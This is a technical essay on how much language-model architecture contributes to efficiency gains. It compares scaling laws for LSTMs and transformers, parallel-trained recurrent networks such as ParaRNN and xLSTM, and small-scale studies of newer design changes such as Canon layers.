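Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web text, in stretches of 1,024 tokens, and compared networks with equal numbers of parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a stretch as well as the transformers did, but they fell behind on later tokens. The LSTM's fixed-size memory would explain this. Both networks use about six operations per parameter per token, so this is close to an equal-compute comparison if both saw the same amount of text, although Kaplan and colleagues didn't design it as one.

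In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) measured how loss scales with compute for LSTMs and transformers trained on 23,000 hours of voice commands to predict the next ten frames of a recording. Both networks approached the same irreducible loss. The scaling exponent was 0.167 for the LSTM and 0.197 for the transformer, so halving the reducible loss took 63.5 times the compute with an LSTM and 33.7 times with a transformer. By the formula for $f(C)$, the transformer's relative efficiency improves about 1.4-fold for every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

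The LSTM was better at small sizes, though. Sanderson and colleagues attribute this to the overhead of attention, which is plausible for the smallest networks given Droppo and Elibol's operation counts. In a transformer with 128 units per layer, comparing tokens with each other takes as many multiplications as the rest of the layer once the context reaches 768 frames, or less than 8 seconds of speech. In the 11-layer transformer, with 704 units per layer, the context has to reach about 42 seconds before this happens.

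### A direct test on text

Gundlach and colleagues ran the most detailed equal-compute comparison for language. They trained three kinds of network on web text:

- a plain LSTM with a single layer, following a strong recipe from 2017
- a transformer resembling the 2017 original, with layer normalization after each block and sinusoidal position codes
- a modern transformer with normalization before each block, rotary embeddings and a newer activation function

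The transformers had about 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had up to 20.5 million. Each network trained on 40 tokens per parameter, in texts of 128 tokens. The researchers searched for the best learning rate separately for each kind of network, testing eight rates at each of 11 widths in short trial runs. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a line to the lowest losses that each kind of network reached at each level of compute:

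| Network | Coefficient $a$ | Exponent $b$ | Extra compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 | about 31,000-fold |
| 2017-style transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 | about 2,400-fold |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 | about 1,700-fold |

Each coefficient is the line's value at a budget of one FLOP. The transformers have higher coefficients than the LSTM, but their lines are steeper and lie below the LSTM's throughout the relevant range of compute. The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, so most of the change in slope came from replacing the LSTM and little came from later components.

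With these exponents, the modern transformer's compute-equivalent gain grows about 1.9-fold for every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. The 29-fold gap at a reducible loss of 2.5 extrapolates beyond the LSTM experiments, because the LSTM's fitted line reaches that loss at about $8 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs and its largest run used about $10^{17}$. At $10^{17}$ FLOPs, the fitted lines give a gap of about 14-fold, the largest that the LSTM experiments directly support.

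Gundlach and colleagues then extended the lines to the compute budgets of real models. They took these budgets from a trend for notable models that reaches $2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs in 2025 and grows 4.2-fold per year. This trend implies budgets of about $2 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs for 2017 and $10^{22}$ FLOPs for 2023.

| Point of comparison | LSTM's compute relative to the transformer's | FLOPs the LSTM would need |
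|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss of 3.4 | 7.9 times | about $10^{16}$ |
| Largest LSTM run | about 14 times | $10^{17}$ |
| Reducible loss of 2.5 | 29 times | about $8 \times 10^{17}$ |
| Budgets of 2017 | 77 times | about $1.5 \times 10^{20}$ |
| Budgets of 2023 | 352 times | about $4 \times 10^{24}$ |

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain the roughly 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 that the survey of language models implies. The latest version of their paper accounts for a 3,360-fold gain, while the first version and the abstract they presented at ICML in 2026 both gave 6,930. In the latest version, the switch from the LSTM to the transformer contributes a factor of 352, about 72% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The remaining factor of about 9.5 comes from other changes, including the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between parameters and data.

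### How far can the lines be trusted?

The total depends heavily on the difference between the two exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the LSTM's loss at $10^{16}$ FLOPs at its measured value, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The fitted exponents have a statistical error of at most 0.001, but that accounts only for the scatter of the points around the lines, not for the possibility that the LSTM was poorly tuned or that its line bends at larger sizes.

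Tuning can make a large difference, as one of the team's own checks shows. The 2017 recipe included dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting. Removing it lowered the loss of an LSTM with 3.3 million parameters from 6.5 to 5.9. By the LSTM's fitted line, getting the same improvement from scaling would take about eight times the compute, which is as large as the whole measured gap between the transformer and the LSTM at a reducible loss of 3.4. Dropout was clearly unsuited to networks that see each text only once, so other settings may matter less. But most of the remaining settings also came from a recipe for much smaller datasets, and the researchers concede that a wider search could improve the LSTM's scaling.

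Gundlach and colleagues' choice of a single layer was reasonable for the LSTMs they tested. Droppo and Elibol found that an LSTM does best with one layer for every 256 units of width, and Gundlach and colleagues' widest had 384 units. A two-layer version did worse at every size and had a lower scaling exponent. But by the same rule, an LSTM 4,096 units wide should have 16 layers, so extending the one-layer trend to 2023 compute budgets describes a network that nobody would choose to build. Droppo and Elibol's LSTMs also had layer normalization and residual connections, which make deep networks easier to train, and their scaling exponent was 85% of the transformer's, compared with 72% for Gundlach and colleagues' plain LSTM. Speech, which Droppo and Elibol studied, may scale differently from text, but a better LSTM design could also explain part of the difference.

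Another problem is that most of the LSTM's compute went into scoring possible next tokens rather than into its recurrent layer. The vocabulary had 50,257 tokens, and each network used a single table of token vectors both to read tokens and to score possible next ones. In the largest LSTM, this table held about 19.3 million of the 20.5 million parameters, so scoring took roughly 94% of the arithmetic for each token. The largest transformer had more than half of its parameters in its layers.

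Making the LSTM wider thus mostly enlarged the table, so the experiment shows little about how a mainly recurrent network scales. The recurrent layer grows with the square of the width and the table grows linearly, but the layer would match the table's size only at a width of about 6,300. Kaplan and colleagues saw clean scaling trends for transformers only after they excluded such tables from the parameter count. However, a second recurrent layer would have added only about 6% to the largest LSTM's compute, and the two-layer version still did worse, so using more compute for recurrence is apparently not enough by itself.

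The setup could bias the result in either direction. Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs fall behind on tokens late in a long context, so using texts of only 128 tokens may understate the transformer's advantage. But the gradient reached back only 32 tokens in the LSTM, which limited what the LSTM could learn about longer-range patterns even within those texts.

Translation offers a rough check at a much larger scale. GNMT used about $1.4 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs, almost exactly the amount that the lines imply for an LSTM matching a 2017 transformer. At that point, the lines imply that the LSTM needs 77 times as much compute as the transformer. Hernandez and Brown estimated a ratio of 9 for GNMT, and Vaswani and colleagues' published compute figures give about 6.

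The comparison is rough, because translated sentences are short, the measure is translation quality instead of loss, and the FLOP figures are estimates based on chip time. GNMT was also a much stronger design than a plain LSTM, with several layers, residual connections and an attention mechanism for looking back at the source sentence. The factor of 77 may well be right for a plain one-layer LSTM, but it probably overstates the transformer's advantage over the best recurrent systems of the time.

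Anson Ho, who assessed the paper's first version for Epoch AI, concludes that the experiments support the idea of gains that grow with scale, but aren't "a slam-dunk argument". He doesn't want to rely too much on one paper, and notes that the growth of the gain might itself depend on the range of compute tested. According to Ho, the team had little compute. Its final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips. Ho criticizes an extrapolation of five orders of magnitude, and the one for the LSTM is even longer. The largest LSTM run used about $10^{17}$ FLOPs. By the full factor of 3,360, an LSTM would need nearly $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOPs to match a modern transformer with a 2023 budget, which is more than eight orders of magnitude beyond the data.

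### Earlier evidence that architecture barely changes the exponent

Two older studies seem to contradict the claim that the transformer improves faster with scale than the LSTM. One of them, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness et al., 2017), tested only recurrent designs, so it doesn't show how a transformer would have scaled. It trained two-layer LSTMs, four-layer LSTMs and recurrent highway networks, which have a different internal structure, on up to 40% of a billion-word dataset, and chose the best model size for each amount of data. All three improved with more data at about the same rate, with an exponent of about 0.066, although the four-layer LSTMs were about 1.5% worse throughout.

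In *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (2022), Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues trained translation models with about 300 million parameters on up to 512 million sentence pairs. The same data exponent fitted an ordinary transformer, a transformer without a separate encoder, and a hybrid with a transformer encoder and an LSTM decoder, so a weaker design could match a better one with a constant factor more data. But the hybrid still used a transformer to read the source sentence, and Bansal and colleagues say they don't know whether the result would hold for very different architectures.

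Both studies also measured how loss falls with data, but scaling with compute depends on parameters too. The compute exponent is $b = \alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$, where $\alpha$ is the exponent for parameters and $\beta$ is the exponent for data. With the values fitted by Hoffmann and colleagues, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$, $b$ is about 0.15. A network with the same $\beta$ but an $\alpha$ of 0.18 has a $b$ of about 0.11, roughly 71% as high, which is close to the ratio that Gundlach and colleagues found between the LSTM and the modern transformer. Two networks can thus improve equally with extra data while one improves much less with extra parameters.

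Hestness and colleagues found a small example of this. The best size for a two-layer LSTM grew as $D^{0.69}$, where $D$ is the amount of data, while the best size for a four-layer LSTM grew as $D^{0.78}$. The deeper network needed more additional parameters, and so more compute, to get the same benefit from new data. The older studies are therefore compatible with a steeper compute line for the transformer, but they aren't evidence for one.

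### An LSTM run beyond the serial limit

The transformer has the steeper scaling line in both the text and speech results, and on text it was already ahead at the smallest sizes Gundlach and colleagues used for their estimates. It therefore used compute more efficiently than the LSTM, even without its advantage in parallel training, and the gain probably grows with scale. The evidence is good for a gain of around 10 times and moderate for the gain growing with scale. The figure of 352 times is a projection for one simple kind of LSTM.

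The 2023 figures also hold only if an LSTM could have used the extra compute. An LSTM would need about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOPs to match the 2017-style transformer at a 2023 budget, and nearly $4 \times 10^{25}$ to match the modern one. At the critical batch sizes measured for transformers, an LSTM trained with data parallelism alone could use roughly 1 to $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOPs in 100 days on H100-class chips, depending on the length of the text segments. The smaller run is near the top of that range, and the larger one is about eight times the top of the range.

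If that serial limit holds, nobody could have carried out the larger run without accepting a training time of years or finding a way around the limit. The compute-equivalent gain of 3,360 would then describe a hypothetical LSTM, not an option developers had. The transformer's two advantages also reinforce each other. Because the transformer's scaling line is steeper, the LSTM needs more and more extra compute to keep up as budgets grow, but the serial limit restricts how much of that compute it can use.

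## Do recurrent networks catch up once they train in parallel?

Researchers can now train several kinds of recurrent network on all positions in a text in parallel, rather than one at a time as with the LSTM. At sizes up to 7 billion parameters, these networks predict text about as well as transformers of the same size, but they are worse at looking up details from earlier in the text. They also use most of the transformer's parts besides attention, and those parts seem to explain more of their improvement than parallel training does.

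### The parallel scan

A recurrence is *linear* if it multiplies the old state by one number and adds another, and neither number depends on the old state:

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + b_t$$

Two such steps in a row have the same form as one:

$$h_2 = (a_2 a_1)\,h_0 + (a_2 b_1 + b_2)$$

A chip can therefore merge steps 1 and 2 before it knows $h_0$. Merging is also *associative*, meaning that the chip can merge steps 1 and 2 and then add step 3, or merge steps 2 and 3 first, and get the same result. The *parallel scan* uses this freedom to merge many steps at the same time. With 8 tokens, it works as follows:

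1. Each position merges its own step with the one before it. Position 8 then covers steps 7 and 8.
2. Each position merges its result with the one two places back. Position 8 then covers steps 5 to 8.
3. Each position merges its result with the one four places back. Position 8 then covers steps 1 to 8, and every other position also covers everything from step 1 onward.

If every $a$ is 0.5 and every $b$ is 1, the pair at position 8 starts as (0.5, 1) and becomes (0.25, 1.5), then (0.0625, 1.875), then (0.0039, 1.992). Starting from a state of 0, the eighth state is therefore 1.992, the same as after eight separate steps.

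In general, $L$ tokens take about $\log_2 L$ rounds, so 2,048 tokens take 11. This version does more total arithmetic than a serial calculation, needing 17 merges for 8 tokens instead of 7.

An ordinary LSTM can't use the scan directly. Its gates depend on the previous state, so the chip can't compute $a_t$ until it has computed $h_{t-1}$.

### Making the recurrence linear

The simplest solution is to remove that dependence. Feng, Tung and colleagues (2024), in *Were RNNs All We Needed?*, did this to the LSTM and to the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a similar network with fewer gates. Their *minLSTM* updates its state by

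$$h_t = f_t \odot h_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{h}_t$$

where $\odot$ multiplies vectors entry by entry. The network computes the forget gate $f_t$, the input gate $i_t$ and the new content $\tilde{h}_t$ from the current token alone. It also drops the output gate and the tanh functions. Depending on how large the state is relative to the input, minLSTM has only 15% to 38% as many parameters as an LSTM layer.

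Feng and colleagues report results comparable to those of transformers on a range of tasks. But the contents of a minLSTM layer's memory can't affect what that layer forgets. The model needs stacked layers for this, because a higher layer receives the states of the layer below as its input.

### Solving a nonlinear recurrence in parallel

Danieli and colleagues, at Apple, kept the recurrence nonlinear. Their method, ParaRNN, treats a text of $L$ tokens as a system of $L$ equations with the $L$ states as unknowns:

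$$h_l - f(h_{l-1}, x_l) = 0, \qquad l = 1, \dots, L$$

It solves them with Newton's method, which improves a guess by repeatedly solving a linear approximation:

1. Guess all the states at once, by treating each token as if it were the first in the text.
2. At every position, compute the error $r_l = f(h_{l-1}, x_l) - h_l$ and the derivative $J_l$ of the update with respect to the previous state.
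3. Compute the corrections $\delta_l = J_l\,\delta_{l-1} + r_l$. This is a linear recurrence, so a parallel scan can solve it.
4. Add the corrections to the guess and repeat from step 2.

Each iteration makes at least one more state exact, so $L$ iterations always suffice, but needing that many would remove the benefit of training in parallel. In Danieli and colleagues' tests, three iterations were enough for both the LSTM and the GRU, before and after training. The backward pass is linear in the gradients, so it needs only one scan.

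The method takes a lot of compute and memory because the derivative $J_l$ is a matrix. For a state with 1,024 entries, the matrix would have about a million entries at every token. Danieli and colleagues therefore simplified both networks so that each entry of the state depends only on its own previous value and the current token. (In the LSTM, each entry has two linked values.) The entries no longer mix inside the recurrence, so the later feed-forward layers have to combine them.

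ParaRNN ran the recurrence up to 665 times as fast as simple token-by-token code. That comparison covers only the recurrent layer, and the serial code wasn't carefully optimized, so the figure greatly overstates the speedup for a complete network.

### Parallel LSTMs against transformers

Danieli and colleagues trained networks of four sizes on texts of 2,048 tokens, setting the amount of data roughly by the Chinchilla rule. They compared their LSTM and GRU with a transformer and with Mamba2, a leading network with a linear recurrence. The table gives *perplexity*, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

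| Parameters | Transformer | Parallel LSTM | Parallel GRU | Mamba2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion | 17.00 | 18.40 | 18.56 | 16.49 |
| 1.4 billion | 12.90 | 13.11 | 13.20 | 12.26 |
| 2.9 billion | 10.97 | 10.87 | 10.92 | 10.13 |
| 7 billion | 9.55 | 9.16 | 9.19 | 8.62 |

By Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, the LSTM needed about 1.7 times the transformer's compute to reach the same loss at the smallest size, but at the largest size the transformer needed about 1.5 times the LSTM's. However, the 7-billion-parameter LSTM took 1.4 times as long as the transformer per training step, which cancels most of that advantage.

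Benchmark scores at 7 billion parameters were close too:

| Benchmark | Transformer | Parallel LSTM | Parallel GRU | Mamba2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 34.3% | 37.5% | 39.7% | 40.0% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 63.0% | 62.5% | 65.9% | 69.8% |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 61.5% | 57.7% | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 75.0% | 75.2% | 76.7% | 76.7% |

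All four networks scored between 23% and 27% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so that benchmark can't separate them.

The trend in perplexity rests on only four model sizes, and the team tried just three learning rates and three weight-decay values for each network. A somewhat better-tuned transformer could reverse the order at 7 billion parameters. But the difference is small, whereas earlier LSTM experiments would lead us to expect a large deficit for the recurrent network.

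### The xLSTM scaling study

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger comparison, between 292 transformers based on Meta's Llama 2 and 380 xLSTMs. The models had 80 million to 7 billion parameters, and individual training runs used up to $8.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs. This version of xLSTM has a linear recurrence, and its state is a matrix, which can hold far more than an LSTM's vector. The xLSTMs reached a lower loss than the transformers at every compute budget in the study.

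Three of the paper's five authors belong to NXAI, the company behind xLSTM, and one of them, Sepp Hochreiter, co-invented the original LSTM. The main experiments also used texts of 8,192 tokens, which favors xLSTM because attention takes a lot of compute on long texts. Beck and colleagues counted all of that compute, whereas the common $6ND$ rule leaves it out. They also tested 2,048 and 16,384 tokens, and xLSTM won at both lengths, with a larger lead on the longer texts.

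The advantage seems to come from model size. An xLSTM uses less compute to relate tokens to each other, so it can be larger on the same compute budget. When Beck and colleagues chose the best model size for each budget, both designs had nearly the same loss at a given model size.

The two designs also scaled at almost the same rate. With 22 training tokens per parameter, the exponent was 0.050 for the transformer and 0.047 for xLSTM. At those values, the transformer would gain on xLSTM by a factor of only about 1.15 for every tenfold increase in compute, compared with about 1.9 against the plain LSTM in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. (The two studies fitted their curves differently, so this comparison is approximate.)

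### How much did parallel training contribute?

Parallel training can't explain why these networks match the transformer at equal compute. A scan computes the same states as a serial loop, apart from small numerical errors, so the network learns the same things from the same text in less time.

The improvement in loss must therefore come from other changes. Danieli and colleagues replaced the attention in a modern transformer with a recurrent layer. They kept the transformer's residual connections, normalization and feed-forward layers, and added a short convolution and a gating step from Mamba. Their 7-billion-parameter model had 32 layers. Gundlach and colleagues' one-layer LSTM had none of these components.

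The best evidence that these parts matter comes from a network whose recurrence ran serially during training. *M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) put a nonlinear GRU into modern blocks and trained it on 100 billion tokens. Like the parallel LSTM, the GRU caught up with the transformer only at the larger size. With 410 million parameters, it had a perplexity of 25.8 on Wikipedia text, compared with 23.3 for the transformer. In a mixture of experts with 7 billion parameters, about 1.1 billion of them active for each token, the GRU reached 14.8 and the transformer 14.9.

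The serial GRU was slower than a transformer, but in separate speed tests with texts of 4,096 tokens, it still processed almost half as much text per day. Its training run used about $7 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs on 64 H100 chips, with at most 16 texts per chip at a time, far fewer than the 300 or so that a simple recurrent network needs to use a chip fully. Modern blocks help keep the chip busy with fewer texts because their feed-forward layers, which do much of the arithmetic, can process all the tokens of a text at once.

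These results also help explain the old LSTM's poor scaling. If Gundlach and colleagues' scaling trends held at the compute of Danieli and colleagues' largest run, about $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs, an LSTM would need roughly 300 times as much compute as a transformer, but the modernized LSTM needed slightly less than the transformer. Most of the projected gap therefore comes from the shallow, plain network used in the earlier experiments, not from gated recurrence in general.

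The original gap can still be correct, because Gundlach and colleagues measured the effect of adopting the whole transformer, not just attention. Results from the recurrent networks of 2025 and 2026 suggest that attention accounts for a modest share of the gain in loss, at least on texts of a few thousand tokens. A cleaner test of parallel training would train the same recurrent network with serial and with parallel software, on the same cluster and with the same deadline.

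### What parallelism costs

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, argued that being easy to parallelize limits what a network can compute. A calculation that finishes in a few parallel rounds cannot include a long chain of steps that each need the previous result. They proved that a circuit of fixed depth can do everything a transformer does in one pass over text of any length, if the precision of the transformer's numbers grows only with the logarithm of that length.

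The problems that such circuits can solve form a class called TC⁰. Complexity theorists believe, but haven't proved, that TC⁰ excludes some tasks that are easy to do step by step, such as tracking the order of five objects through a long series of rearrangements. Merrill and Sabharwal speculated that any design as parallelizable as the transformer will have similar limits. The result concerns exact answers on sufficiently long inputs, and it doesn't cover a transformer that writes out intermediate steps and reads them back.

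*Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang et al., 2026) extended the theory to recurrent networks. Linear networks need circuits only slightly deeper than a transformer's, although some can probably solve problems that transformers can't. Nonlinear networks can express even harder problems, but probably need a depth that grows with the square of the logarithm of the text's length. For texts of 64,000 to 1 million tokens, that means a depth of roughly 256 to 400, instead of the 16 to 20 needed if depth grew with the logarithm itself.

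ParaRNN's three iterations are consistent with this. Three scans are a shallow calculation, so they can reproduce a nonlinear network only when a shallow calculation is enough. The trained LSTM and GRU evidently met that condition on ordinary text.

Nonlinear networks have an advantage on small tests of state tracking. Danieli and colleagues' one-layer LSTM and GRU always identified whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones, while Mamba2 and a transformer scored 51% and 53%, close to chance. That task lies within TC⁰, so the low scores reflect a weakness of those one-layer networks rather than the theoretical limit. Mishra and colleagues found that a GRU tracked rearrangements of three objects with at least 99.5% accuracy over sequences four times as long as those in training, while Gated DeltaNet, a popular linear network, failed to learn the task.

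Other researchers are looking for ways to keep a nonlinear recurrence without the long serial loop:

- Gaudreault and Mao (2026), in *Parallel Recursive LSTM*, merge neighboring states in a tree, which takes about $\log_2 L$ rounds even though the merging is nonlinear. Their network solved 6 of 15 artificial-language tasks, compared with 5 for an LSTM and 2 for a transformer, but they didn't test it on ordinary text.
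- *ParaTTT* (2026) describes a nonlinear memory that trains with a fixed number of parallel iterations. At 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters, it had lower perplexity than Mamba2 and Gated DeltaNet.
- Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, keep the serial loop but try to shorten each step. Their recurrent networks did best with only two to four layers, each of them wider or with more parallel parts, while networks without recurrence benefited from more depth. The language tests used only about a billion tokens.

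### Recall from a fixed-size memory

Perplexity averages over all tokens, and most of them don't require the network to find one particular fact far back in the text. Mishra and colleagues measured that ability separately, on six sets of questions whose answers appear in a passage. These are their results for the 7-billion-parameter models:

| Network | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average retrieval accuracy |
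|---|---|---|
| GRU | 14.80 | 25.2% |
| M²RNN (nonlinear, with a matrix as its state) | 13.80 | 37.9% |
| Mamba2 | 13.73 | 41.8% |
| Transformer | 14.94 | 45.5% |
| Mamba2 with attention in one layer out of eight | 13.10 | 55.1% |

The GRU matched the transformer in perplexity but answered far fewer questions correctly. The difference was greatest on FDA, a set of questions about facts in regulatory documents, where the GRU scored 5.2% and the transformer 67.0%. The GRU's small, fixed-size memory probably explains this.

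Enlarging a recurrent network's state improves its results. When Mishra and colleagues enlarged the state of the 410-million-parameter M²RNN without changing the number of parameters, retrieval accuracy rose from 19.8% to 27.1% and perplexity fell from 24.2 to 22.8. They think older recurrent networks did poorly mainly because their states were too small. But in another of their tests on the same text, adding a forget gate to a plain recurrent network helped nearly as much as replacing its vector state with a matrix 63 times as large. The gate lowered perplexity from 33.5 to 27.0, and the matrix lowered it to 26.4.

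Adding a few attention layers helped more than enlarging the state. The mixed network in the last row of the table beat the pure transformer on both measures, although the team used the same learning rate for every design and didn't tune the transformer separately. All the mixed network's layers still train in parallel.

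## Why do small experiments find little gain from newer model designs?

Modern blocks greatly improved recurrent networks, but transformers seem to have gained surprisingly little from recent design changes. In runs of up to $10^{19}$ FLOPs, Patel and Han found that six years of published recipes cut the compute needed by a factor of only 3.7. This is partly because the changes were modest. But small runs are also too noisy to detect many real gains, and they can't show whether an older design would have failed in a much larger run.

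### Six years of recipes and data

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose one published model recipe and one public collection of training text, then trained a model with each of the 49 combinations. The recipes, which range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, include the network, optimizer, learning-rate schedule and starting weights. The collections range from OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens from web pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which is far larger and more carefully filtered.

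They then measured how performance grew across five compute budgets from $10^{17}$ to $10^{19}$ FLOPs, using the best model size at each. Loss isn't a fair way to compare models trained on different text, so Patel and Han scored them on OLMES, a set of ten relatively easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice.

| What changed from 2019 to 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year | Range (one standard deviation) |
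|---|---|---|---|
| Model recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 | 1.19–1.29 |
| Data | 12.0 | 1.51 | 1.45–1.57 |
| Both | about 15 | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 |

The total gain from the newer recipe and better data together, found by compounding the yearly rate over six years, is well below 44, the product of the two separate gains. Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent because adding a fixed number of points for each recipe and each data collection explains 88% of the variance in scores at $3.16 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs. But gains that add in benchmark points multiply in compute only if every combination improves at the same rate as compute grows. If the total is accurate, the 2025 recipe added only about 25% to the gain from better data.

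These ranges leave out the uncertainty that tuning adds. Patel and Han tuned only the peak learning rate, at five combinations of model size and data, and extrapolated to the rest. For OLMo 2, they used the learning rates its developers published for small models. The benchmarks are noisy too. At $10^{19}$ FLOPs, GPT-NeoX scored below the older GPT-2 even though it had lower loss on held-out web text.

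The 12-fold gain from data may not carry over to large models either. A small model can store less of what it learns, so it benefits more from careful selection, while a large one may need more text than strict filtering leaves. Models also score higher on OLMES when they are trained on a particular kind of text. The Pile, a varied collection that includes code, patents and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText. In a larger study that Gundlach and colleagues cite, with budgets of $10^{20}$ to $10^{22}$ FLOPs, most older web collections were within a factor of 3 of one another.

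### Changing one part at a time

Gundlach and colleagues measured individual components in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters by comparing how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, which takes about $10^{15}$ FLOPs.

| Older choice | Newer choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm after each block | RMSNorm before each block | 1.87 |
| SGD with momentum, which also uses past gradients | AdamW | 1.67 |
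| Sinusoidal position codes | Rotary embeddings | 1.44 |
| GeLU, a smooth version of the ReLU | SwiGLU, which adds a learned gate | 1.17 |
| Layer normalization before each block | RMSNorm before each block | 1.09 |
| Other learning-rate schedules | Cosine schedule | less than 1.05 |

The combined gains were smaller than the product of the separate gains. If the relevant gains multiplied, the modern transformer would need 3.55 times less compute than the 2017-style one, but the measured factor was 1.33. With the switch from the LSTM included, the predicted factor was 21.7 and the measured factor was 7.9.

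The parts of a modern network suit each other, so replacing one with an older one can hurt performance more than introducing the newer part improved it. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might then run worse than a Model T. Some benefits probably also overlap. For example, warmup and normalization before each block both prevent damage from large gradients early in training.

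The factor of 1.33 is uncertain. It comes from fitted scaling lines, and comparing individual training curves gives 2.7. But the two transformers' scaling exponents, 0.093 and 0.089, are so close that the gain would grow only about 1.1-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. It would rise from 1.33 at $10^{15}$ FLOPs to about 3 at $10^{23}$.

Both experiments omit some of the most important recent changes. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to Steven Byrnes's post on algorithmic progress, lists techniques in DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 that Gundlach and colleagues didn't test, including mixtures of many small experts and the MuonClip optimizer. OLMo 2 doesn't use mixtures of experts either. Gundlach and colleagues credit mixtures of experts with a constant 2-fold gain, but Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates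 a 7-fold gain at $10^{22}$ FLOPs, and the other estimates 20-fold at $10^{20}$. These estimates differ widely, but both suggest that small experiments leave out a gain that matters at scale.

### Two explanations and what they predict

The simplest explanation is that, apart from such omissions, later designs added little. Byrnes comes close to this view in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, but the post treats techniques that make long texts practical to process separately and doesn't estimate their value. Patel and Han instead argue that later designs mainly kept large runs feasible.

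Their own experiment hardly needed such help. By the Chinchilla rule, a budget of $10^{19}$ FLOPs pays for a model of about 290 million parameters. One H100 running at 40% of its peak could train it in about seven hours, so nothing has to be split across chips or kept stable for months. (Their version of the GPT-3 recipe did have gradient spikes on The Pile, so instability isn't confined to large models.)

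The explanations imply different gains at larger budgets. Suppose the 2025 recipe has a gain of 3.7 at $10^{19}$ FLOPs. If later designs added little, the gain stays at 3.7 or grows slowly, as it does between Gundlach and colleagues' two transformers. If the 2019 recipe has a ceiling, the gain stays at 3.7 up to the ceiling and then rises in proportion to compute, because extra compute no longer improves the older model. The ceiling of $10^{24}$ FLOPs in the table is only illustrative.

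| Compute available to the 2019 recipe (FLOPs) | Constant gain | Gain growing 1.1-fold per tenfold compute | Ceiling at $10^{24}$ FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{19}$ | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| $10^{24}$ | 3.7 | 6.1 | 3.7 |
| $10^{25}$ | 3.7 | 6.7 | 37 |
| $10^{27}$ | 3.7 | 8.2 | 3,700 |

All three columns start at the same number, so a measurement at $10^{19}$ FLOPs can't distinguish between them. A much lower ceiling is unlikely, because GPT-3 kept GPT-2's basic design, and training its 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs, some 30,000 times Patel and Han's largest budget. If the 2019 network design has a ceiling, it is probably above GPT-3's compute. Better software for splitting models across chips helped make such runs possible, but this is separate from the changes in network design between GPT-2 and OLMo 2.

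### A gain that small experiments missed

Small experiments can also miss an ordinary efficiency gain because of noise. The best example is the *Canon layer*, which Allen-Zhu (2025) introduced in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.1. A standard transformer moves information between tokens only through attention, even when a token just needs to know what came immediately before it. A Canon layer adds a direct route from the three preceding tokens:

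$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{i=0}^{3} w_i \odot h_{t-i}$$

Here $h_t$ is the vector at position $t$, and the network learns the weights $w_0$ to $w_3$. Adding the layer at four places in each transformer block increases the number of parameters by at most 0.15%.

Canon layers clearly helped small networks on artificial reasoning tasks. But in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text, the improvement was mostly too small to distinguish from noise. Allen-Zhu found that changing only the random starting weights or the data order could shift benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4%. Each run used about $8 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs, roughly 80 times Patel and Han's largest budget.

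Part 4.2 of the *Physics of Language Models* series (Allen-Zhu, 2025) repeated the comparison with 10 to 20 times as many tokens. It compared Llama-style transformers with and without Canon layers, each trained at its two best learning rates. The Canon version also applied rotary embeddings to only a quarter of each attention head's dimensions, so the results measure the combined effect of both changes.

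| Parameters | Tokens | Average gain on 13 benchmarks (points) | Gain on MMLU (points) | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 1 trillion | 1.2 | 2.5 | 25% |
| 1.3 billion | 2 trillion | 1.0 | 1.3 | 37% |
| 3 billion | 1 trillion | 1.5 | 2.9 | 32% |
| 8 billion | 1 trillion | 0.8 | 1.8 | 28% |

The last column shows how much earlier the Canon model reached the ordinary model's final MMLU accuracy. The paper rounds the saving at 8 billion parameters to 30%. MMLU accuracy can move by 2 to 3 points between checkpoints, so no single row is strong evidence. The main evidence is that the Canon version had the higher benchmark average in all eight pairs of runs with the same learning rate.

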